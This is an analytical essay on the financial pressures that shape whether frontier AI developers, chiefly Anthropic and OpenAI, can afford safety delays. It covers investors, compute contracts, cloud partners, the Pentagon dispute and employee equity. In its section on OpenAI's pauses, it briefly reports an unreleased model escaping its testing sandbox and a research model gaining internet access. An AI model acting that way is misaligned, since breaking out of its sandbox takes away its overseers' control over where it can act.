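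Amodei does not think six weeks is trivial. He and Lifland may both be right, since a delay can be long in a race between companies but short compared with the time it takes to make a dangerous technology safe. Shareholders care mainly about the race, and they had some reason to be relaxed because Anthropic's main rival had also slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn. If so, fewer customers would find a better model elsewhere while they waited for Anthropic's.

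*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for a slower pace. Its sequel asked for laws that would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that endangered the public. Semblen records that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day calling for shared safety standards. An investor who read both might have thought binding rules more likely, and rules that slowed every developer would spare Anthropic the cost of slowing down alone. But they would also delay the whole industry's sales, and Amodei wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they complied with the new laws. Overall, the proposals could either raise or lower Anthropic's value.

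The shares probably rose because revenue rumors, index buying and the wider recovery had created strong demand, and the essay gave investors no reason to stop buying. The price had already risen 11% on Friday, so Monday's 16% gain can be explained without a change in how investors viewed AI safety. The gain does show that a leading developer could announce a six-week safety delay without provoking a rush to sell, but it doesn't establish that markets reward safety delays in general. Managers choose which delays to make and when to disclose them, and a developer that expects investors to react badly may never make the announcement that would test that expectation.

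### The report that models were too dangerous to release

On 24 November, six days before the essay, Axios reported that employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' strongest internal models were too powerful to release safely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) said that models held back for safety earn no revenue, and that investors have priced chipmakers, data center builders and cloud companies on the assumption that new models will keep arriving on schedule. It argued that markets had paid little attention to safety concerns until then, but that a warning from inside the companies was harder to dismiss.

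Anthropic's shares fell that day to their lowest close since the listing. Together with the rise on 30 November, this may suggest that investors fear a hold with no end date but will accept one that ends in January. If the employees' fears were right, the most valuable models might be withheld for an unknown time, whereas Amodei gave a date and a list of improvements to be made, though he warned that the date might slip.

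The prices don't support such a clear contrast. The shares had already dropped from $97.17 to about $84 by the morning of 20 November, four days before Axios published its report. They fell only about $3 more by the close on 24 November, which was unremarkable for a share whose price typically moved by at least 6% a day. On 25 November, nothing was reported that made the models safer to release, yet the shares recovered. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic rises 6.1% after-hours as AI sector rallies* (2026) reported that they opened at $78.00 and were at $82.79 after the close, and linked the recovery to gains across AI companies and news of record orders at the computer maker Dell.

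The warning also contained little that investors could use. The anonymous employees did not list the models concerned or estimate how long the companies might withhold them. A shareholder who took the report seriously would have had to guess whether Anthropic would lose a month's sales or several years' worth.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did, and for a more worrying reason. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test models. The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

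Investors had good reason to respond differently to these pauses. Anthropic said it was acting before anything had gone wrong, while OpenAI's announcements came with evidence that something already had. The signal S in the earlier formula could therefore have been sharply negative for OpenAI's pauses.

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and its partners' share prices are a poor substitute. If a pause delayed all of OpenAI's profits by two weeks, then at a required return of 10% a year, the company would lose about 0.37% of its value, or $3.1 billion at its March 2026 valuation. Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder, has a stake of a little under a quarter and would bear roughly $740 million of that loss. If Microsoft were worth $3 trillion, its shares should fall by about 0.025%, which is far too little to distinguish from a normal day's trading. Even if the pause cost OpenAI ten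 times as much, Microsoft's shares should fall by only about 0.25%.

It is also unclear which way the shares of OpenAI's partners should move after a pause. Microsoft sells its own models and might win customers while OpenAI pauses. Oracle and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and a customer under contract may have to pay for machines that sit idle during a pause. Their shareholders would worry only if they thought a short pause was the start of a longer slowdown. Nvidia also sells chips to OpenAI's competitors. SoftBank is more exposed to OpenAI than most partners are, but it has other large investments whose prices change daily. Two weeks of lost training would not be enough to explain a sharp fall in any of these shares.

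OpenAI shares trade privately, but a buyer who disliked the pauses could wait instead of offering a lower price, and with few trades, prices would be slow to reflect the weaker demand. Investors who wanted to value the company lower because of the escape or the pauses would have their best opportunity when it next raised money.

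## The need for new capital and the cost of computing commitments

A developer can turn down a poor offer from investors if it doesn't need their money. Whether it needs the money depends largely on its contracts for computing power, which it has to sign years before anyone knows how much revenue the computers will bring in. The payments fall due on schedule, even if the model whose revenue was meant to cover them is late.

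At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a developer that reserves too little computing capacity may lose customers to competitors, while one that reserves too much may not earn enough to pay for it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A developer that reserved a sensible amount can end up with too much if it delays a release for safety reasons.

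### How fixed bills shorten the wait

A company that spends more than it earns can keep going for

cash ÷ (computing bill + other costs − revenue)

months, where the amounts in brackets are monthly. Suppose a developer has $12 billion in the bank. Each month it owes $3 billion for computing, spends $1 billion on everything else and takes in $3 billion, so its cash will last a year. If the computing bill doubles before revenue grows, the same $12 billion lasts three months. A three-month delay to the next model would use up a quarter of the cash in the first case and all of it in the second.

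The company with the doubled bill has to raise money before the delay ends, which gives some investors much more influence than others. Investors who bought new shares two years ago can sell them to someone else, or vote if the shares carry votes, but they can't get their money back from the company. Investors whom the company is now asking for money can refuse or offer a lower price, even without a vote or a board seat. An investor who has agreed to pay in installments already owns part of the company but can withhold the remaining payments if the contract allows it.

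### Anthropic's cash and its bills

Outsiders can make this calculation for Anthropic using the figures in its prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists $131 billion on hand, roughly $800 billion of computing commitments and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, based on the first version, which appeared in October. The November amendments barely changed cash ($131.9 billion) and revenue ($16.96 billion), but they raised the commitments to $895.4 billion and then to $900.9 billion. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the stated total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments.

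Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion of the total to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales in June 2026, and that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. They quote Anthropic's admission that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

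Anthropic's computing commitments fall due over almost two decades. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, that the total reaches $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and that nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. If the second figure includes the first, payments will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. That would be about three times Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter of 2026, which was $9.9 billion, or nearly $40 billion a year.

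Against this, Anthropic had $131.9 billion at the end of September and sold nearly $118 billion of new shares in November. The total is about $250 billion, before fees and autumn spending.

### Six weeks and several years

With that much cash, Anthropic could have afforded to stop selling everything for six weeks. At the third-quarter pace, it would have lost about $7.8 billion of revenue, or 3% of $250 billion. The delay it announced on 30 November was much milder, because its existing models stayed on sale.

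Postponing training might even save a little money. Herrera and Kahn report that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on running its models for customers. In the third quarter it also spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which Rijo reports costs significantly more than multi-year capacity. If chips set aside for training can serve customers for six weeks, Anthropic can rent less short-term capacity. The saving depends on how many chips suit both jobs and on when the short-term contracts end.

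A long halt is harder to afford because the company's bills keep growing while its models age. The table below roughly estimates how long the money would last. It starts with $250 billion in October 2026, as if the November share sales had already happened, and uses the computing payments above. It also assumes $20 billion a year for all other costs, slightly less than the third-quarter pace because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares.

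| Yearly revenue during the halt | Cash left after one year | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (third-quarter pace) | $227 billion | Around the end of 2030 |
| $34 billion (half that pace) | $193 billion | Summer 2029 |
| None | $159 billion | Late 2028 |

The first row is probably too optimistic for a developer that stops improving its models for years, since its customers can leave and its rivals can undercut it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, even though it was releasing better models at the time. The table also leaves out payments beyond the stated total, which would use up the cash sooner. But Anthropic might renegotiate its contracts or rent out its unused capacity.

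Even with no revenue, the company could pay its bills for about two years. Its managers would feel the pressure much earlier, though, because they would have to approach investors well before the cash ran out. If the halt had cut the valuation before new money from $1.1 trillion to $200 billion, existing shareholders would have to give up 20% of the company to raise $50 billion, instead of a little over 4%.

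Anthropic needs about twice its third-quarter revenue to cover its costs in the years when its bills are highest. Nolan puts revenue growth in that quarter alone at 47%, so investors can reasonably expect the company to reach that level soon if its models remain competitive. A six-week delay hardly changes that expectation. But if a halt lasted long enough to make investors doubt it, the company would be in danger even while it still had plenty of cash.

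### Investors' conditions at OpenAI

OpenAI depended more on new money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. In two funding rounds, investors used this dependence to influence how the company was organized.

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. A nonprofit controlled the company, and a cap limited how much investors could earn. Press reports at the time described the investment as notes that would convert to ordinary shares if OpenAI restructured within two years as a for-profit company without the cap. If it missed the deadline, the money would become debt according to some reports, while according to others investors could renegotiate the valuation or ask for their money back.

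OpenAI's next funding round came with an earlier deadline for restructuring. In March 2025, the company announced that it would raise up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, in a round led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. SoftBank told its shareholders that $10 billion would come first and up to $30 billion at the end of the year, with other investors supplying a quarter of the total. If OpenAI did not restructure by 31 December 2025, the total could fall to $20 billion. This potential reduction of $20 billion was almost as much as OpenAI's operating loss for the year.

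OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company said the nonprofit would stay in charge. It completed the restructuring on those terms two months before the deadline, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December.

The investors got shares with no cap on returns, but the nonprofit kept its power to choose the directors. SoftBank may have cared more about its return than about who controlled the board, or it may have thought the nonprofit unlikely to use its power against shareholders. The reported conditions didn't require OpenAI to release any model or drop any test. But removing the cap made a fast and risky release worth more to shareholders, because they would now keep the profits from an enormous success that would previously have gone to the nonprofit.

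### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Critics have accused Anthropic of yielding to its investors in a less visible way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

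Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) published on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, the new version introduced a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding, as well as regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. A developer without adequate safeguards no longer has to stop, but it has to explain the risk if it decides to continue.

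The old commitment was weaker than many people thought, because from the start the policy let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the essay cites a longtime critic who recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast.

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops, those with the weakest protections take the lead. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, largely accepted this argument and found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing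 protections. But they warned that many companies had modeled their policies on Anthropic's and might now follow its example.

The essay accuses Anthropic of weakening the policy step by step, each time at a higher valuation. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions, and the rating organization SaferAI lowered its score for Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9. Version 3.0 came out the same month Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The essay cites a PitchBook estimate that Anthropic's valuation made sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and argues that no company with such a target could honor a promise to stop.

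The dates alone can't establish this. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion in September 2023 to $965 billion in May 2026, so almost any change to the policy, including one that made it stricter, would have come at a higher valuation than the previous change. For example, Version 3.2, which came after Anthropic had removed the pause requirement, gave the company's outside trustees the power to demand external review of its risk reports, but the timing doesn't show that investors asked for that. Better models could also explain both trends, because they make a company more valuable and its safety problems harder to solve.

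*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes a similar case against the company but explicitly does not claim that the valuation caused the change. It also reports that the $30 billion round closed on 12 February, 12 days before the new policy appeared. Those investors had already paid and could not withhold their money over the policy, which makes the simplest version of the charge less plausible. They may have known that the change was coming, or Anthropic may have been thinking of the next round, in May. No published contract or testimony supports either possibility, whereas SoftBank disclosed its condition for OpenAI in writing, with an amount and a deadline.

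*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* itself argues that investors ignored SaferAI's lower scores, which weakens the case for direct pressure. If investors took so little notice of the policy, they probably did not demand changes to it. They could still have influenced Anthropic indirectly. A company that fears losing customers to a rival also fears that investors will then pay less for its shares, and managers may not distinguish between the two worries. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not one that would interfere much with its business plans.

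Competition explains the change well enough without any demand from investors. To show that investors mattered, critics would need evidence such as board minutes in which directors discussed how the pause commitment would affect a funding round.

### When money lets a developer wait

Raising money can also make it easier for a developer to slow down. A company with $250 billion can forgo a few billion in sales without anyone's permission. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Few companies could afford to keep such a promise for long, and it would hardly be credible from a company that had to raise money every few months.

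Anthropic has also held back a valuable product without losing its investors. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in April 2026 the company judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release and instead gave access to around forty companies. The next month, investors bought new shares at more than twice the February valuation, though they may have been rewarding evidence of a powerful model more than Anthropic's caution.

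In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. He also noted that its business plan relied on AI that speeds up AI research, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later, and ten days after collecting the money from its listing, Anthropic announced a unilateral six-week delay to its next training run. It could have afforded this without the listing, since it had $131.9 billion before it sold shares to the public and had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus. The timing suggests that the money from the listing made the delay possible, but this is the same kind of inference that the critics drew from the valuations.

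The announcement also shows that the policy's wording may matter little for short delays. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a prediction market in which the probability that Anthropic would ever pause under its policy had fallen from about one in three to 2% by June 2026. Anthropic then delayed a training run by six weeks, although the policy no longer required it to. The traders may not have had such a short delay in mind, and a company with this discretion can also decide against stopping. Still, the cost of a delay probably influenced the decision at least as much as the policy's text did.

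Capital lets a developer delay a release for safety only until it commits the money elsewhere. Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service alone grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first prospectus and its first amendment. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth, so it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. A safety delay affects the accounts in much the same way as weak demand, so the margin that protects the company against slow growth can also pay for a delay. Each contract it signs before its revenue catches up reduces that margin.

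## Pressure from cloud partners and large customers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, resellers and competitors as well as its shareholders. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a safety delay can only sell the shares or complain. A partner like Amazon might withhold promised money, steer customers toward another developer's model, or offer its next batch of chips to someone else. Which of these it can do depends on its contracts, which the companies publish only in part.

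### What the partners are entitled to

The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the companies to hand over internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes rights that few shareholders have. At least one cloud company could advise the leaders of its AI partner, at least one received advance notice of important decisions, and one looked at weekly revenue trends. A partner with all these rights would hear about a planned safety delay before other investors did, and could see within weeks how much revenue the delay was costing.

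In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud. Under such a rule, a developer that wanted to try out a risky model for a month on its own service, where its staff can watch for misuse, would have to give the model to the cloud company at the same time or release it to nobody. The rule sets no release deadline, so it hinders a gradual release but not a complete delay.

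Several partnerships also gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. According to another document, if the developer ran out of money, the cloud company could rent the computers to others or use them itself. The developer would find it much harder to replace the computers, so it had more to lose in a dispute.

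The FTC's staff removed names and prices from their findings, which draw on documents from up to September 2024. They noted that the cloud partners had used their rights to differing degrees. The findings therefore show what a cloud company could do to a developer, though perhaps none has done all of it.

### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Their contract had an unusual clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had publicly defined as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a person. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and announcing that decision might have let it end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would announce AGI too early.

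In principle, the clause let OpenAI withhold its most powerful models from a partner with products to sell. But it was a poor safeguard, because it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI whether or not the technology was dangerous.

The two companies have since rewritten the contract twice. The table compares the terms Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 with those Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026.

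| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that OpenAI has reached AGI | An independent panel must verify OpenAI's declaration | Payments no longer depend on technical progress |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Sales through other clouds | Mostly barred for programming access to models | Allowed, but products ship first on Microsoft's Azure cloud |
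| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Computing | OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal | Microsoft remains the main cloud partner |

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyzes the company for its customers, both concluded from the April wording that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI can therefore no longer cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI.

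If OpenAI decided a model was too dangerous to release, Microsoft might still have a claim to the methods behind it. The October terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research until 2030 at the latest, including models "intended for internal deployment or research only". The October announcement mentions "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI but doesn't define them, and the April announcement doesn't mention the research rights.

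OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services is the term most likely to make a delay expensive. Microsoft has not published a schedule, but if OpenAI spread the purchases evenly over ten years, it would owe $25 billion a year, nearly twice its 2025 revenue. As with Anthropic's commitments, releasing a model late doesn't reduce the amount owed.

The revenue share gives Microsoft its own reason to dislike delays. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20%, so if a delay cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales, Microsoft would receive $1 billion less that year. Whether Microsoft later recovered the money would depend on the cap, whose size is secret. If OpenAI reaches the cap before the end of 2030 even with the delay, Microsoft receives the same total slightly later. Otherwise, Microsoft earns nothing on sales that slip past 2030, so it has reason to grow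 less patient as that date approaches.

Although OpenAI promised to ship products first on Azure, the announced terms set no release dates and give Microsoft no veto over a delay. If Microsoft tried to punish a safety delay now, OpenAI could sell through Microsoft's competitors, which the old contract largely prevented. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in connection with a cloud deal, and that Microsoft hinted at disputing the arrangement but took no legal action.

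Microsoft has alternatives too. Since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and it also sells Anthropic's models. Even in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview the FTC quotes, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." Because Microsoft has other models to sell, it loses less when OpenAI delays a model and so has less reason to object, but if it did object, it could more easily leave the partnership.

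### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

When the FTC's staff collected their documents, press reports put Anthropic's spending commitments at a minimum of $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. By November 2026, Sean reports, the minimums were $110.0 billion and $121.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) calculates that Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June, with another $15 billion available under a financing agreement.

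Amazon and Google cannot vote their shares, so most of their influence comes through contracts. Anthropic had to publish many of these contracts when it filed to go public, with the most sensitive numbers blacked out. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding depends on milestones measured in computing capacity.

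Google's condition comes closest to a contractual penalty for a safety delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic must earn $20 billion in a quarter to unlock $10 billion of funding. If holding back a model lowers Anthropic's revenue from $20.2 billion to $19.8 billion, the delay costs $400 million in sales and puts the $10 billion out of reach. A company just above such a target would be in much the same position as the companies that strain to meet an earnings forecast. A condition like this also withholds money when revenue is weak and the developer needs it most.

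Outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to any target. But it had roughly $250 billion after its listing, so even losing access to all $30 billion would not force it to release a model. The same condition would have been far more threatening a year or two earlier.

Amazon's condition should matter less, since a developer can keep installing chips while it delays a model. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, from Anthropic in place of cash for rent on its chips, so Anthropic could also keep those chips during a delay without using up its cash. But the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so an unpaid balance would double in just under eight years. The rate rises to 13% on notes issued in what the contract calls a Breach Period.

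The cloud companies' power as resellers may have peaked. Their marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The figure for the first nine months of 2026 was about 44%, so the third-quarter share must have been close to 40%. Anthropic also signs contracts directly with the customers and pays the cloud company a fee, according to the prospectus quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). A cloud company could stop recommending Claude, but it could not simply take over the customers' contracts.

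A short delay gives Amazon and Google little reason to object. Anthropic still owes them minimum payments, so as suppliers they lose revenue only if Anthropic would have bought more than the minimum. If a six-week delay reduces Anthropic's value by $12 billion, Amazon's loss as a shareholder is about $1.8 billion and Google's is about $1.6 billion, which are small sums for companies of their size.

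Amazon would also hurt itself by pushing Anthropic too hard. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, describes Anthropic as crucial to Amazon's custom chip business and the largest user of those chips. Amazon needs to convince other companies that the chips can train the best models, and Anthropic is its main evidence.

A longer delay, of a year or more, might require Anthropic to renegotiate its payments, and its suppliers could ask for something in return.

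### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI developers to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reports that officials responded by threatening to end Anthropic's contracts, invoke the Defense Production Act (a law that lets the government direct private industry) to force it to remove the safeguards, or designate it a supply-chain risk. The government had previously used that designation only for foreign adversaries.

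O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, report that a day before the 27 February deadline, Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million. Anthropic then had revenue of about $14 billion a year, so it could afford to lose the contract. The greater danger was that the government would bar every Pentagon contractor from using Anthropic's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. If the government had forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Claude, Anthropic could have lost the marketplaces that brought in almost half its revenue, as well as much of its computing power.

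Anthropic's backers tried to calm the dispute. A trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI expressed concern about the designation in a letter on 4 March, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Some investors contacted people they knew in the administration, mainly to prevent a ban covering all contractors. Fortune reports that the investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq approached other shareholders to look for a solution, and that some investors were unhappy with Amodei's hard line.

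Individually, the large partners were more careful. Fortune, citing Semafor, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Jassy also met Amodei around that time. Amazon had billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic, but it also had its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect. An investor that did no other business with the government would have had less reason to keep quiet.

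Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic went to court and that in August a federal district court found the government's actions retaliatory and a violation of the company's right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the two courts were considering parallel designations under different laws, and that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

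The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any developer that keeps the technical means to enforce safety limits on a military customer.

Anthropic has not shown publicly how much business it lost. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that the company "may experience material revenue losses" from these events. Nolan adds that, according to the filing, customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection. Such warnings are weak evidence that the losses were large, because companies include them partly to keep shareholders from later suing them for not disclosing the risk.

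### Why the $965 billion valuation doesn't settle the matter

Three months after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times its valuation in February. Investors might have paid more if Anthropic had agreed to the terms, so the increase does not show that the refusal cost the company nothing.

Particle News reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time of the May round. Investors valued the company at about 27 times its annualized revenue in February and between 20 and 21 times in May. At the February ratio, it would have been worth nearly $1.3 trillion in May. That difference doesn't measure what the dispute cost, since investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows. But sales growth alone can explain the higher valuation, so the dispute could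 still have reduced Anthropic's value substantially. If it had lowered that value by only 5%, shareholders would have lost about $50 billion, some 250 times the value of the contract.

*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) notes that $15 billion of the round came from large cloud providers' earlier commitments, including $5 billion from Amazon, so those companies were not deciding in May whether the refusal had made Anthropic a worse investment. The rest came from investors who chose to take part, and anyone the dispute had frightened away could stay out.

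The buyers also did not know how the dispute would end. They may have expected Anthropic to win in court or settle, and the unfavorable appeals ruling came four months later. As Anthropic began preparing its listing in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might value the shares lower because the company is legally required to consider the public benefit, especially if events like the Pentagon dispute reminded them of that duty.

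The refusal may also have helped Anthropic, for example by making recruitment easier or winning the trust of foreign customers, and the valuation would reflect those benefits too. The round does show that a developer with very fast growth could refuse its own government, lose the contract and still raise all the capital it wanted, though a developer with flat sales might not have been able to.

### Customers who want safer models

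The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, but other large customers may want more. A bank suffers directly if an AI agent leaks its clients' records or deletes its files, and it can switch to another provider. Sellers seem to believe customers care about this. According to the FTC, Microsoft has advertised security features and content filtering as reasons to buy OpenAI's models through Azure. Microsoft has an interest in making this claim, as does Amodei, who makes a similar one for Anthropic.

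Many customers can switch AI developers fairly easily. Cloud marketplaces offer models from several developers, so a business that uses Claude through Amazon can try a different model without changing its cloud supplier. This makes customers' threats to leave after an accident credible. It also makes it easier for them to leave if a developer delays a release for safety reasons and a rival's model becomes better in the meantime.

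Customers' behavior is more useful evidence than their statements about what they value. Axios reported in June 2026 that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models, which suggests that they do shop around, but for price. The earlier finding that share prices fall most after AI accuracy failures is consistent with customers punishing mistakes that affect their own work, though it measures investors' reactions rather than lost sales.

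In the same month, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer to comply. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. The shutdown was an unintended test of customers' patience, and a harsher one than an ordinary safety delay, because customers lost models they were already using.

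Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew by 47% in the following quarter, so customers did not leave en masse. Some may still have left. The reported figures imply growth of roughly 140% in the quarter before, and the withdrawal could have contributed to the slowdown, along with price cuts and the difficulty of sustaining such fast growth. Customers may also have been more forgiving because the government had caused the interruption. They might react differently to a developer that chose to withdraw a model and could do so again.

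Even customers who care about reliability mostly want protection for themselves. A model that never loses a bank's data might still help a stranger design a weapon, and the bank would have no reason to notice. Customer contracts could even discourage caution. If large customers respond to episodes like the June withdrawal by demanding refunds whenever a model becomes unavailable, a developer that discovers a danger after release will owe them refunds for switching the model off.

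## Employee shares, private share sales and lockups

Employees can put more pressure on a developer than most customers can, because the developer can't build anything without them and many have most of their savings in its shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the $83 offer price, these were worth nearly $250 billion. That averages about $44 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, although early employees hold far more than recent ones. A 20% fall from the offer price would have cost employees about $48 billion in total.

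How much an employee worries about such a fall depends on when she can sell.

### How employees get shares and sell them

Employees usually earn their shares over several years. A stock option lets them buy a share later at a price set when the option is granted, while a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share after a waiting period. Both vest in stages, and an employee who leaves normally loses whatever has not vested.

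Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, disclosed the terms of one such award in *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), a report that senior insiders must file when they trade. His option originally covered 14 million shares at $1.299 each. A quarter of it vested in April 2025, and another forty-eighth vests every month as long as he stays. By late November 2026, 31 forty-eighths had vested. If he had left then, he would have given up the right to buy nearly 5 million shares, worth about $450 million at the closing price on 27 November. Ordinary employees have much less at stake, but vesting gives them the same kind of reason to stay.

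At a private company, even vested shares are hard to sell. The company's rules typically forbid holders to transfer shares without its consent, and often let the company or its investors buy them first at the price an outsider has offered. Most employees therefore wait for a tender offer, in which the company and investors agree on a price and a total amount to be bought. The company decides who may take part and how much each person may sell, and employees then have a few weeks to accept. If they offer more shares than the investors want, everyone sells fewer than they offered.

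Leaving before a tender offer can be expensive. Many companies give departing employees about 90 days to exercise their vested options before they expire. An employee may have to pay for the shares, and sometimes tax as well, without being able to sell any to raise the money.

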